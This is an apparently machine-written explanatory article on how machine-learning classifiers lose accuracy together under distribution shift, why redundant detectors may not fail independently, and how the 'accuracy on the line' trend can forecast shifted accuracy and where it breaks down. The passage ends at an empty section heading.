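# Correlated degradation of machine-learning models under distribution shift

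## Redundant classifiers and the assumption that they fail independently

Correlated degradation is the tendency of different machine-learning models to lose accuracy together when the data they are used on differ from their training data. It matters when engineers add a second or third model as a backup for the first, because a backup that fails on the same inputs adds little protection. Accuracy scores alone can't show how much protection a backup adds, because they don't measure how often the models fail together.

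### Classifiers, accuracy and shifted data

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as a tissue sample to "tumour" or "no tumour", or a camera frame to "pedestrian ahead" or "road clear". To build one with machine learning, developers collect examples, each with its correct category, or label, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model until its answers match most of the labels. Before training, they set aside some labelled examples as a held-out test set. The model's accuracy is the share of these it classifies correctly after training.

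A detector is a classifier with two answers, alarm and no alarm. It can miss a real danger (a false negative) or raise a false alarm (a false positive). Accuracy combines both kinds of error, which can be badly misleading when danger is rare. If one frame in a thousand shows a pedestrian, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate but misses every pedestrian. A safety argument therefore usually requires the miss rate, the share of dangerous cases in which the detector raises no alarm, or the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases in which it raises one.

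Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that a small test error indicates good performance only on new samples from the same distribution as the training set, meaning a source that produces each kind of input about as often as before. Data from that source are in-distribution (ID), and data from a changed source are out-of-distribution (OOD). A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model receives later. Such shifts can occur when kitchen robots enter unfamiliar homes, cars drive in new cities, or software for satellite images has to work on next year's pictures. In this field, an environment is a set of conditions, such as a hospital, a season or a sensor, under which the distribution stays fixed.

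In 2020 such a shift reached face recognition almost overnight, when people began to wear masks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew masks digitally onto photographs from a set of about six million, then tested whether 89 commercial algorithms from before the pandemic could match a masked face with an unmasked photograph of the same person. The most accurate algorithms failed to recognise a person about 0.3% of the time without masks and about 5% of the time with them. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed in 20% to 50% of masked cases. False positives, in which the software accepts a stranger as the right person, held steady or fell slightly, so a shift can multiply one kind of error without increasing the other. Real masks might have given somewhat different figures. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces*, from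 December 2020, records error rates up to ten times lower in some newer algorithms, but that improvement required new software and came after the shift.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also traces less visible shifts to gaps in the training data, training on simulations that differ from the real world, and changes in the mix of cases. A change in the mix can raise the error rate because training tends to keep overall error low by doing worse on rare cases and better on common ones. For example, if a veterans' hospital adopts a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital, cases that were rare in training may become routine.

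### Two ways of combining detectors

Redundancy means giving the same job to more than one component, so that the system keeps working when one fails. The National Academies count it among the basic tools of safety engineering. They also conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because they cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. That shortfall is a large part of why redundancy appeals here, since two classifiers together might be good enough even if neither is alone.

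The benefit of adding a second classifier depends on how the designer combines it with the first. Suppose a car brakes when either a camera-based detector or a radar-based detector reports an obstacle. The car then misses an obstacle only if both detectors miss it, but a false alarm from either one makes the car brake unnecessarily.

When a system acts only if both detectors agree, it takes false alarms from both to trigger a response, but a miss by either is enough to prevent one. Designers choose this arrangement when acting wrongly would be worse than acting late. The US military, for instance, follows a rule of "dual phenomenology". *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes this rule as a requirement that two different information sources, mainly infrared satellites and radar stations, confirm an incoming ballistic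 missile before a retaliatory strike. Richter and Tom warn that when software fuses the readings of several sensors into a single result, operators may no longer be able to trace a detection back to separate sensors, in which case the second confirmation loses its meaning.

Joint failure occurs when all the classifiers in a redundant set are wrong on the same input. The joint failure that matters is a joint miss when either of two detectors can raise the alarm alone, and a joint false alarm when both must agree to raise it. A claim that two detectors "rarely fail together" is useful only if the reader knows whether it refers to joint misses or joint false alarms.

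Intermediate rules are possible with more than two detectors. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, consider a committee of pedestrian detectors in which any single member can raise the alarm. They expect false detections to increase as the committee grows, so they turn to rules that require a minimum number of members to be right, such as two out of three. Such a rule reduces false alarms but gives less protection against misses.

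Overlap between the detectors' errors is harmful for some kinds of error but not for others. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives a numerical illustration with two steps of a software pipeline, each of which fails 5% of the time. If the failures were independent, at least one step would fail in 9.75% of runs and both would fail in 0.25%. With the measured correlation between the steps, the figures are about 8.3% and 1.67%. The correlation leaves more runs free of failures but makes a double failure 6.7 times as likely. If a car brakes when either detector signals, overlapping false alarms are therefore mildly beneficial because the car brakes needlessly less often, but overlapping misses defeat the purpose of the second detector, which is to catch what the first one misses.

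### The 1-in-10,000 claim

Two detectors in the either-one arrangement that each missed 1% of dangerous cases in testing would together miss one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001) if their failures were independent. Under the same assumption, adding a third detector of the same quality would reduce the figure to one in a million.

The multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent. Gottschalk and colleagues write F₁ for the event that the first classifier's answer differs from the true label, and F₂ for the same event in the second. Independence then means

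P(F₁ and F₂) = P(F₁) × P(F₂).

Both probabilities here refer to dangerous cases only. Independence requires the second detector to miss only 1% of the dangerous cases that the first has missed, which is a much stronger assumption than it looks from the arithmetic. The cases that the first detector misses are hardly a random sample. They may be pedestrians at dusk or half hidden behind a van, and the second detector would have to do as well on these as it does on average.

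Mobileye, which develops driving systems for cars, divides its perception system into a camera-only subsystem and one that uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It argues that this separation increases independence, in the sense that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' separate miss probabilities. Using different sensors is a sensible way to make failures overlap less, but measurement is needed to determine whether the overlap is as low as that product.

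Multiplying the two miss rates is attractive mainly because it saves test data. Mobileye gives this as one reason for its design, since it can validate each subsystem separately against a much lower target. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in N independent test cases is (1 − p)^N. An assessor who wants 95% confidence needs that chance to be below 5%, so N must be roughly 3/p. Directly proving a joint miss rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 dangerous cases without a joint miss. Showing that one detector misses fewer than 1% takes about 300, or about 370 if the assessor allows for there being two tests to pass. The saving is larger for the vision system of a driverless car. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that direct evidence of better-than-human safety would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames, and that two independent subsystems would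 reduce this to about 52 million. Assuming independence can therefore make an otherwise impossible test programme feasible, though still expensive, which gives everyone involved a reason to assume it.

Nuclear engineers have long been suspicious of this assumption. They call it a common cause failure when a single cause disables several components at once. In the UK, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets a rough limit on the reliability that can be claimed for redundant systems. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) advises that claims should generally be no better than one common cause failure per 100,000 demands, and that a figure of one in 10,000 or one in 1,000 may be appropriate for a complex or novel system. ONR presents the limit as its own judgement of what the data can support. It is now revising the principles, and *Nuclear industry and public invited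 to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected date for the final version. The draft, also titled *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, lists design errors and software errors among the things redundancy cannot protect against, and states that the possibility of a common cause failure limits overall reliability however many systems run in parallel.

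ONR was writing about reactors, and its numbers do not apply directly to image classifiers, but I think it is fair to assume that its reasoning applies to any system whose parts share inputs or design.

A distribution shift could plausibly make redundant classifiers fail together, because fog or a mask affects the input to every classifier classifying the same scene.

Studies that test whether redundant classifiers fail independently have tended to find that they do not. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and everyday objects, and found correlations between their errors of 0.57 to 0.74, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the errors coincide. Statistical tests rejected independence even for pairs that differed in training data, architecture and starting weights. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj,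 2026) reports a more extreme case in language-model agents that hand work from one to the other. When both agents ran the same model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Some of that overlap may come from the handoff, since the second agent works on what the first passes to it. But replacing the second copy with a different model weakened the association significantly, so the shared model accounts for part of it.

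### Falling together and failing together

Two classifiers' average accuracies can fall together when the data shift, even if the classifiers are wrong on different inputs. Miller and colleagues found that, across many models and shifts, OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy along a nearly straight line. Each point on their plots records two averages for one model, so the plots do not show which inputs the model got wrong. The published mask results are also averages. They show that accuracy declined for all the algorithms, but not whether any two algorithms rejected the same people.

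The answers can be far apart. Suppose two detectors each face 10,000 dangerous cases in the original environment and 10,000 in a shifted one, and each detector's miss rate rises from 1% in the original environment to 10% in the shifted one.

| Environment | Misses by each detector | Joint misses if the errors never overlap | Joint misses if the errors are independent | Joint misses if the errors coincide |
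|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Shifted | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |

The averages fall together in the same way in every column, but the number of joint misses after the shift can be anywhere from none to 1,000. Even in the column for independent errors, the pair misses one dangerous case in 100 after the shift, which is 100 times the rate suggested by the original test. The claim of one in 10,000 can therefore fail because the errors overlap, because the separate miss rates have risen, or for both reasons.

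A shift that makes both detectors worse at the same time is enough to make their failures dependent over the whole period of use, even if their errors are independent within each environment. If an assessor pools the two environments, each detector misses 1,100 of 20,000 cases, or 5.5%, so the product rule gives about 60 joint misses when there are actually 101.

An assessor should first determine, from how the classifiers are combined, whether joint misses or joint false alarms are the danger. The assessor then lists the environments the system will operate in and measures or estimates how often each classifier makes that kind of error in each one. Next, the assessor runs all the classifiers on the same inputs, counts how often they are wrong together, and calculates the probability of joint failure from those counts. If that probability is too high, the assessor looks for classifiers whose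 failures overlap less, tests the new set, and monitors it in service.

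## Measuring how accuracy falls on shifted data

The direct way to measure how often each classifier fails in a shifted environment is to collect labelled examples there and score every classifier on them. Labels are expensive, and the work must be repeated for each new model. On many shifts, an assessor can instead use the straight-line trend that Miller and colleagues found. After scoring enough models on both the original and shifted data to fit the line, the assessor can estimate a new model's accuracy on the shifted data by scoring it only on the original data.

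### The procedure

The experiment starts from two distributions, for example satellite images from one decade and satellite images from the next.

1. Train many models on examples from the first distribution only. The models can differ in everything else, including their architecture (the basic design of the network or other program), the number of training examples, the random starting values and the training algorithm.
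2. Score each finished model on two labelled test sets, one ID and one OOD.
3. Apply the probit transform to both accuracies.
4. Plot each model as a single point, with the ID value on the horizontal axis and the OOD value on the vertical axis, and fit a straight line.

The fitted line has the form

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + bias.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹, the probit transform, converts a probability back to z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1, and 97.7% becomes roughly 2. If a shift did no harm, every model would score the same on both test sets, and the line would be the diagonal with a slope of 1 and a bias of 0. "Accuracy on the line" is the finding that the points lie close to a straight line even when that line is far from this diagonal.

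Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, because they scored many networks repeatedly during training. The simplest models were nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new image the label of the most similar training images. The others included logistic regression, random forests, dozens of convolutional networks (for years the standard design for image recognition) and vision transformers, which use an architecture first developed for text.

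### Why the probit transform helps

An accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a straight line through raw accuracies can hold only over a limited range. The first published lines were of this raw kind. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected a fresh test set for CIFAR-10, a much-used collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and summarised the results as

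new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%.

The formula works well for the tested models, which scored between 83% and 98% on the original test set. For a model with 40% accuracy on that set, it gives an accuracy of −5% on the shifted data, which is impossible.

The probit transform removes the limits by stretching the scale near its ends. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the number of errors, and this step is about eleven times as long on the probit scale as the step from 50% to 51%. The transform improves the fit modestly but consistently. Miller and colleagues measure the fit by R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for. For both CIFAR-10.2, a second remake of the CIFAR-10 test set, and a remake of the larger ImageNet test set, they report an R² of 0.98 on raw axes and 1.0, after rounding, on probit axes. The logit, a similar transform common in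 statistics, fits equally well, so the improvement doesn't depend on using the bell curve.

Slopes fitted to raw accuracies are not comparable with slopes fitted to probit-transformed accuracies. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a probit slope of 0.842 and a bias of −0.216 for a version of the same remade CIFAR-10 test set. The raw slope is 1.69, yet both formulas give a new accuracy of about 88% when the original accuracy is 95%. But at an original accuracy of 60%, the raw formula gives 29% and the probit formula gives 50%.

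### How well the line fits

The table lists a selection of the fits that Miller and colleagues obtained on probit axes.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, collected again by the same method | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same categories from another image source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
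| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 categories | ImageNet-V2, collected again by the same method | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-rendered objects whose position and orientation the model estimates | The same objects on unfamiliar surfaces | 39 | 0.975 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | Photographs from cameras not used in training | 66 | 0.881 |
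| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Photographs from cameras not used in training | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result is probably the most reassuring for practical use, because the shift came from real changes in the world between the two periods, not from an experiment's design. The models sort images into 62 kinds of land or building use. Each model's shifted score is its accuracy in whichever of five world regions it handles worst, which was generally Africa, so the line is not just a property of overall averages.

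The wildlife fits are much looser. The models must identify the animal, if any, in each photograph from 182 categories, and the shifted photographs come from 48 cameras whose angles, lighting and backgrounds were not in the training data. The models are scored by macro F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score for a species combines the share of its photographs that the model identifies correctly with the share of the model's identifications of that species that are correct. Macro F1 is the average of these scores, so rare species count as much as common ones. Many species have ten or fewer test photographs, which makes their scores very noisy. Some of the scatter must come from this noise and some may be real, but the published fits do not separate the two. Models pretrained on ImageNet also follow a different line from the others.

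R² compares the scatter around the line with the spread of the whole collection, which is large when the collection runs from very weak models to very strong ones. A value of 0.997 can therefore coexist with errors that matter to someone choosing between two good models. The size of the miss in percentage points is more useful. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for the remade CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets and the satellite images, the line predicts shifted accuracy to within one percentage point for any model trained in the ordinary way, by minimising average error on the original training data. Their results support this hypothesis but don't prove it. A miss of one percentage point is unimportant when the predicted error rate is 16%, but would be serious for a system that is supposed to be wrong once in a thousand cases.

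The same team tested whether changing a model's depth or training would move it off the line, using three kinds of model, one weak, one moderate and one strong. They varied the depth of the strong network from 18 to 101 layers and its learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, by a factor of a million. They scored it after each of 350 passes through the training data. They also retrained all three kinds on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1,000 to 40,000 of its 50,000 images. Accuracy varied a great deal, but the points stayed close to the existing line, with an R² of 0.99 in each case. Experiments with the fog images, CINIC-10 and the satellite data gave similar results, though with somewhat more scatter for accuracy in the worst region.

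So a developer who tunes a classifier better, or trains it on more data of the same kind, can expect its accuracy after the shift to rise too, but only by the amount the line predicts. Likewise, on these shifts, giving a backup classifier a different network design does not make its accuracy fall by less than its ID accuracy implies.

### Converting one accuracy into the other

For CIFAR-10.2, Baek and colleagues give a slope of 0.768 and a bias of −0.287. If a classifier scores 95% on the original test set, the probit of its accuracy is 1.645. Multiplying by the slope gives 1.263, and adding the bias gives 0.976. Φ(0.976) is 0.835, so the predicted accuracy on the shifted data is about 84%. The next table repeats the calculation for other accuracies on the original test set.

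| ID accuracy | Probit of ID accuracy | Predicted probit after the shift | Predicted OOD accuracy | Growth in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.842 | 0.359 | 64.0% | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 1.282 | 0.697 | 75.7% | 2.4 times |
| 95% | 1.645 | 0.976 | 83.5% | 3.3 times |
| 99% | 2.326 | 1.500 | 93.3% | 6.7 times |

The fraction of accuracy a model keeps under shift differs between models, as does the factor by which its error rate grows. In the table, the 95% model keeps 88% of its original accuracy and the 90% model keeps 84%, while their error rates grow by factors of 3.3 and 2.4. Only the slope is constant, and it applies to the probits of the accuracies. An engineer who measured a tripling of errors on one model and applied the same factor to a better one would underestimate the better model's errors.

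The better model still makes fewer errors after the shift and loses fewer percentage points of accuracy, but its error rate grows by a larger factor. For a redundant pair, the factor is larger still, even on the generous assumption that the two classifiers err independently in each environment. Two 95% models would both be wrong on 0.25% of the original inputs and 2.7% of the shifted ones, nearly eleven times as often.

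The last row of the table is the least certain. The most accurate CIFAR-10 models that Miller and colleagues tested fell slightly below the trend line on CIFAR-10.2 and slightly above it on the earlier remake. Those models were also trained on extra images, so it is unclear whether the extra data moved them off the line or whether the trend bends at very high accuracy, where safety-critical detectors tend to operate.

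Another limit is that these lines describe accuracy, and the miss rate may not change in step with it. An assessor can run the same four steps on dangerous cases alone, replacing each model's accuracy with the share of those cases it detects. The satellite and wildlife results give some reason to hope that other scores will also follow a line, but a straight line for accuracy does not guarantee one for misses, so the assessor would have to plot the points to check.

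Both test sets also introduce sampling error. Recht and colleagues' CIFAR-10 remake has about 2,000 images, and one network's accuracy on it was 85.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 83.5% to 86.7%. That interval is wider than the one-point precision conjectured for the line. For a single model, a prediction from a well-fitted line may therefore be about as good as a small direct test, if the line applies.

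### The remade test sets

Researchers had tuned their models against the same few public test sets for nearly a decade, and many people suspected that this had inflated the scores. Recht and colleagues found the trend while testing that suspicion. They returned to the original image sources, followed the documented collection methods as closely as they could, and assembled about 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

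Every model they tested did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop cancelled roughly five years of progress. The test sets were too large for chance to explain drops of this size. Each point of improvement on the old test set went with more than a point on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the boom in deep learning, ranked 64th among the ImageNet models on both test sets. This pattern does not fit the suspicion that tuning had inflated the scores, because the newest models, which had benefited from the most tuning, should then have gained least on the new images. The team acknowledges that the results are still consistent with a penalty from tuning that is the same for every model.

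The better explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidate photographs, choosing images by how many paid online workers had marked them as showing a given object. In the first set, workers had selected the average image 73% of the time, close to the 71% measured for the original test images, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. In the second set, the selection rate was 85% and accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original. In the third, the rate was 93% and accuracy was 2.1 points higher. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same website, and for each set, models' accuracy plotted against their accuracy on the original fell close to a straight line. A shift that an engineer would struggle to notice or describe can lower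 a classifier's accuracy by more than several years of model development had raised it.

Recht and colleagues also show, with a deliberately simple model, how a straight line on probit axes could arise. Suppose that every image i has a difficulty τᵢ and every classifier j has a skill sⱼ, and that the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(sⱼ − τᵢ). This is the same as saying that the classifier succeeds when its skill exceeds the image's difficulty plus a random disturbance drawn from a standard bell curve. If difficulties in a test set themselves follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then difficulty plus disturbance follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. The classifier's accuracy on the whole set is therefore

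accuracy = Φ((sⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

The probit of the accuracy is simply the fraction inside the brackets, which is linear in skill. With two test sets there are two such equations, and eliminating the skill leaves a straight line with

slope = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and bias = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1),

where 1 marks the original test set and 2 the new one. A negative bias means that the new images are harder on average, and a slope below 1 means that their difficulty varies more. The CIFAR-10.2 line has both features. If the original difficulties had a standard deviation of 1, its slope and bias would correspond to a new standard deviation of about 1.55 and an average difficulty about 0.53 higher.

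The team warns against taking this model as the true explanation, and other assumptions lead to the same line. The model's assumption that an image has the same difficulty for every classifier still matters for redundancy, because it means a hard image is hard for all of them at once. The straight line is what we would see if real classifiers shared their difficulties in this way, but it doesn't prove that they do, since it uses only averages.

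### From remade test sets to other natural shifts

A remade test set is a very mild shift, and the linear trend might have been specific to it. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They fitted lines, on logit axes, to the 78 models trained on ImageNet without special measures for robustness. The R² was 1.00 on the remade ImageNet set, and 0.95 on both ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, and frames from one collection of video clips. On a second video collection it was 0.83, perhaps because the categories there match ImageNet's poorly, and perhaps because 2,530 images are too few to measure each model's accuracy precisely.

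Most training methods designed to make models robust left them on or near the line for these natural shifts. The main exceptions were some of the models trained on much larger and more varied data. Taori and colleagues also found that robustness to artificial disturbances, such as added noise or blur, was a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts. An assessor who has only the original test images therefore has good reason not to rely on blurred copies as a stand-in for images from a new site, even though model accuracies under some artificial shifts, such as fog on CIFAR-10, fall close to a line of their own.

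### What older theory could promise

Before these experiments, the standard theory of learning under distribution shift offered bounds. In their simplest form they state that

|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ d,

where d is a distance between the two distributions. One such distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If d is 0.3, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy may have any OOD accuracy from 65% to 100%. For a visible change the bound becomes useless. Almost any foggy photograph is recognisably foggy, so the distance between clear and foggy photographs is close to 1, and the bound then permits every accuracy there is. Later versions use distances that count only the differences a given family of classifiers can detect. These are tighter, but they have the same form.

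Miller and colleagues point out that a bound of this kind can make OOD accuracy predictable only by forcing it to be nearly equal to ID accuracy. On the measured lines, OOD accuracy is predictable even though it is far from ID accuracy, which is consistent with the theory but not predicted by it. The bound has the advantage of being proven for every classifier, whereas the line summarises only the models that researchers happened to train. An assessor can use the line as a forecast, but it would be a mistake to present it as a guarantee in a safety case.

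### Current vision and language models

Most of the models in the original studies are now old, and today's systems learn from far larger and less well-documented datasets. What counts as in-distribution for these systems is often unclear, so researchers usually compare two test sets without knowing how close either is to the training data. Recent tests mostly support the general trend but rarely reproduce the full procedure.

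The closest test for image classifiers is *CNS-Bench* (2025), which uses generated images with disturbances of continuously varying strength. ID and OOD accuracy were again correlated, and larger models suffered smaller drops. *CNS-Bench* also tested whether size itself helped. Within the DeiT3 family, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy became negative (−0.36) after controlling for ID accuracy. Larger models held up better because they were more accurate to begin with, as expected from the line.

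Language models show a similar relationship in loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compares models' losses on different datasets and finds that they generally follow a shifted power law, meaning a straight line on logarithmic axes after subtracting a constant from each loss. The relation holds across architectures and training settings. Copies of a model saved at different stages of training, or started from different random values, lie on the same line, much as the CIFAR-10 networks did. This is strong evidence that a model's loss on one body of text predicts its loss on another, but a redundancy calculation needs the error rate on a particular task, which loss does not directly give.

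Tests that score answers give similar but coarser evidence. *YourBench* (2025) describes a remade version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, with newly generated questions in seven of those subjects. Eight language models answered both the original and the new questions. The new questions were harder, but the ranking of the models by average score did not change. Across the 56 combinations of model and subject, however, the correlation between old and new scores was only 0.38. Pooling may explain part of that weakness, since difficulty could have risen more in some subjects than in others, and each subject might still have its own linear trend. Even so, an engineer who will use a model for one narrow job should not assume that a trend in averages over seven subjects applies to that job. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports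 that rewording the questions of existing benchmarks changed the accuracies of 34 models but largely preserved their order. A preserved order is a weaker result than a straight line, because an assessor can use it to choose a model but not to predict how far that model's accuracy will fall.

Some researchers now treat the trend as a known effect to control for. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) notes that language models with better in-domain performance are also likely to do better on other data. It removes this effect statistically before testing whether success on one shifted test set correlates with success on another. Without this step, the correlations would mostly reflect that some models are better overall.

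Evidence for a linear relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is weaker for models that take in both images and text. All ten that *OODBench* (2026) covers did far worse on its hard OOD images than on ID images. One of them scored 87.75% on ordinary images and 47.23% on a shifted set where guessing would give 50%. Large falls in every model don't establish a linear relationship, which also requires the better models to stay better by a predictable amount. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) asked 18 such models whether particular objects were present in photographs. They ranked the models once by their errors on questions about random objects, and once by how often they reported absent objects that the scene made plausible, such as a remote control in a living room. The rank correlation was −0.15, where 1 would mean the same order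 and 0 no relation, so the error rate on random objects did not help in choosing a model for the harder questions.

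## Deciding whether the linear trend applies to a given shift

The linear fits described so far all come from shifts that researchers had already measured with labelled data. An assessor who wants to rely on a linear trend for a new hospital or a new camera needs a reason to expect one. Theory gives conditions under which a linear trend must appear, and the known exceptions show which violations of those conditions matter in practice.

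### A model in which the line must appear

Miller and colleagues prove the trend for an artificial task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d numbers. Its average is μ in one class and −μ in the other, and random noise with standard deviation σ affects every number equally and independently. The shift multiplies the class averages by α and the noise by γ. It also pushes the averages a distance β in a random direction Δ, which the models could not have learned:

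μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

The classifiers are linear. Each one multiplies the numbers in the input by a list of weights θ, adds up the results, and answers +1 if the total is positive. Before the shift,

ID accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)),

where θ·μ is the total for the average input of class +1 and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ as a vector. Putting in the shifted values gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) × (θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

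The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, because it depends on how far each one's weights happen to point along Δ. When d is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so this term is small. Theorem 1 makes that precise: with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's distance from the line is at most

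(β/(γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

The permitted deviation therefore shrinks as one over the square root of the dimension.

If α/γ is 0.7 and a classifier has 95% ID accuracy, the line predicts an OOD accuracy of about 87.5%, because the probit of 0.95 is 1.645 and 0.7 times that is 1.15. If β/(γσ) is 0.5 and the input has 100 dimensions, the true figure lies between 84.5% and 90.1% with 95% probability, by the theorem. With 100,000 dimensions, the number Miller and colleagues used in a simulation, the margin is about a tenth of a percentage point. In that simulation, two kinds of linear classifier followed the predicted line closely, as did nearest-neighbour classifiers, which the proof does not cover.

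The theorem is more useful for explaining why a linear trend can appear than for predicting a particular one. Its line has no bias term, so a classifier with 50% accuracy stays at 50% after the shift, but lines fitted to real test sets do have one. An assessor also cannot determine α and γ from a set of photographs. The theorem's assumptions are the useful part, because the linear trend disappears if any of several of them is violated.

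### Noise that hits some features harder than others

The proof assumes that the noise is equally large in every direction, which is rarely true of real inputs. Suppose one classifier relies on a feature with class averages of ±1.645 and a standard deviation of 1, and another relies on a feature with class averages of ±0.1645 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both have an ID accuracy of 95%, but if the shift adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each feature, the first falls to 93% and the second to 63%. If the shift instead doubles the variance of each feature, both fall to 88%.

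The linear trend still holds after any change in noise that multiplies the covariance by a constant. The covariance is the table that records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

Miller and colleagues tested this condition on CIFAR-10. When they added isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction, to the test images, the linear fit was poor (R² = 0.44). When they instead added noise of similar magnitude but with the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93. This is good evidence that covariance matters, because the theory predicted the direction of the result and they evaluated the same models on both sets of images. However, it does not provide a complete rule for when the trend holds. The team could not explain in general why fog preserves the linear trend on CIFAR-10 but isotropic noise does not, or why every disturbance they compared gave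 a more linear trend on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

An assessor can compare the covariance of old and new inputs without labels. A large change in the shape of the covariance, as when a new sensor adds noise to every pixel, is a reason to distrust a linear trend fitted to another shift. An unchanged shape is only weak evidence that the trend applies, since the other assumptions may still fail.

### Shifts and models that are not independent of each other

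The random direction Δ does no harm in the theorem because it is independent of the classifier's weights. An attacker who knows the weights can choose Δ to point directly against them, and then high dimension offers no protection. In the example above, the probit would fall further, from 1.15 to 0.65, and accuracy would fall from 87.5% to 74%. Classifiers with different weights would lose less accuracy under the same attack, so models with equal ID accuracy could differ widely under it. A line measured on natural shifts therefore can't be used to predict accuracy under deliberate attacks, such as a pattern printed on clothing to evade a pedestrian detector.

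The same assumption can fail in the model's favour when the training data include images resembling the new environment. The model's weights may then suit that environment, and it can land above the line. This matters for most current systems, because developers now commonly take a model pretrained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own task. However, models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images stayed on the line of models trained from scratch, though they were more accurate on both the original and shifted test sets. Miller and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that pretraining changed the line for the wildlife photographs because ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which helps with unfamiliar wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

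ImageNet models applied without fine-tuning to CIFAR-10 and its remake, whose categories all occur in ImageNet, formed a separate line, closer to the diagonal but still below it. Some of the usual drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from training on the original CIFAR-10 data, and some from the remade images being harder for current methods. So a line fitted to models trained from scratch may not apply to a fine-tuned or general-purpose model.

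### Camelyon17 and the missing line

Camelyon17 is a collection of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals. A model must decide whether each small patch contains tumour, and the OOD test patches come from a hospital absent from the training data. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and scan the tissue. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%, so ID accuracy barely predicts OOD accuracy on this shift.

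The scatter remained when the researchers averaged each model's results over ten training runs, so random variation between runs does not fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the images, greatly reduced the scatter but did not remove it.

Another possible cause of the scatter is that patches from the same slide or hospital resemble one another, so a test set with many thousands of patches may contain far fewer independent examples. Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by building datasets from altered copies of a few seed images. Repetition in the test set increased the scatter much more than repetition in the training set. This gives an assessor good reason to count patients, slides and cameras as well as images, although it doesn't prove that repetition explains the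 scatter on Camelyon17.

### Spurious correlations and reversed trends

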